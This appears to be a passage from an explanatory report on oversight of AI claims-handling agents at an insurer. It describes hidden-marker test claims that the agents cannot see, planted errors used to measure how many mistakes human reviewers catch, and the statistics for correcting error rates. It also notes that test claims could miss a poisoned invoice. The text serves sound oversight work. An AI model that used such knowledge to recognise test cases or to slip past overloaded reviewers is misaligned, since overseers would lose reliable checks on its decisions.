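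The insurer should choose test claims that its agents have decided correctly many times in a row, so that a single failure is a reason to investigate. If it used 100 ordinary claims a day instead, the normal 4% error rate would produce about four failures a day. Each test claim also needs a marker that reliably stops the payment and the letter but that the agents cannot see. Test claims would probably miss an attacker's poisoned invoice, since it arrives with a different claim.

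### Planted errors for human reviewers

All these methods use answers that people have established, so the insurer should also test those people. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors, either invented or taken from past near misses, among the outputs that reviewers have to approve and measuring how many they notice. For past cases, someone with enough time and resources first works out the right answer, and the operator then compares it with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

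The share of planted errors that reviewers catch can be used to correct the error rate they report. Suppose they catch 36 of 45 planted errors, or 80%. If they find errors in 8% of real claims, the true rate is probably closer to 8%/0.8 = 10%. With only 45 planted errors, the plausible range for the true rate is about 9% to 12%. The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. An obvious planted error, such as a letter addressed to the wrong country, would make the reviewers look better than they are.

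A falling detection rate can be a sign that reviewers have too much work, even when the agents' charts look normal. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking it alongside queue length, approvals per hour and time spent on each case. They advise slowing the process, pausing less important agents or adding staff if the load exceeds what reviewers can handle. An operator who looks only at the number of errors found might think the agents have improved when overworked reviewers are missing more errors.

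Adding one planted error to the 20 daily checks takes about 5% of the reviewers' time, and collecting 45 results takes 45 days. The insurer must also remove each planted error before it reaches a customer. Some planted errors should copy the faults the insurer fears most, such as a complete and tidy claim file that contains last year's policy. If no reviewer notices the old policy, the insurer learns that its human checks would miss a faulty import, and it can give reviewers the signed contract before a real import fails.
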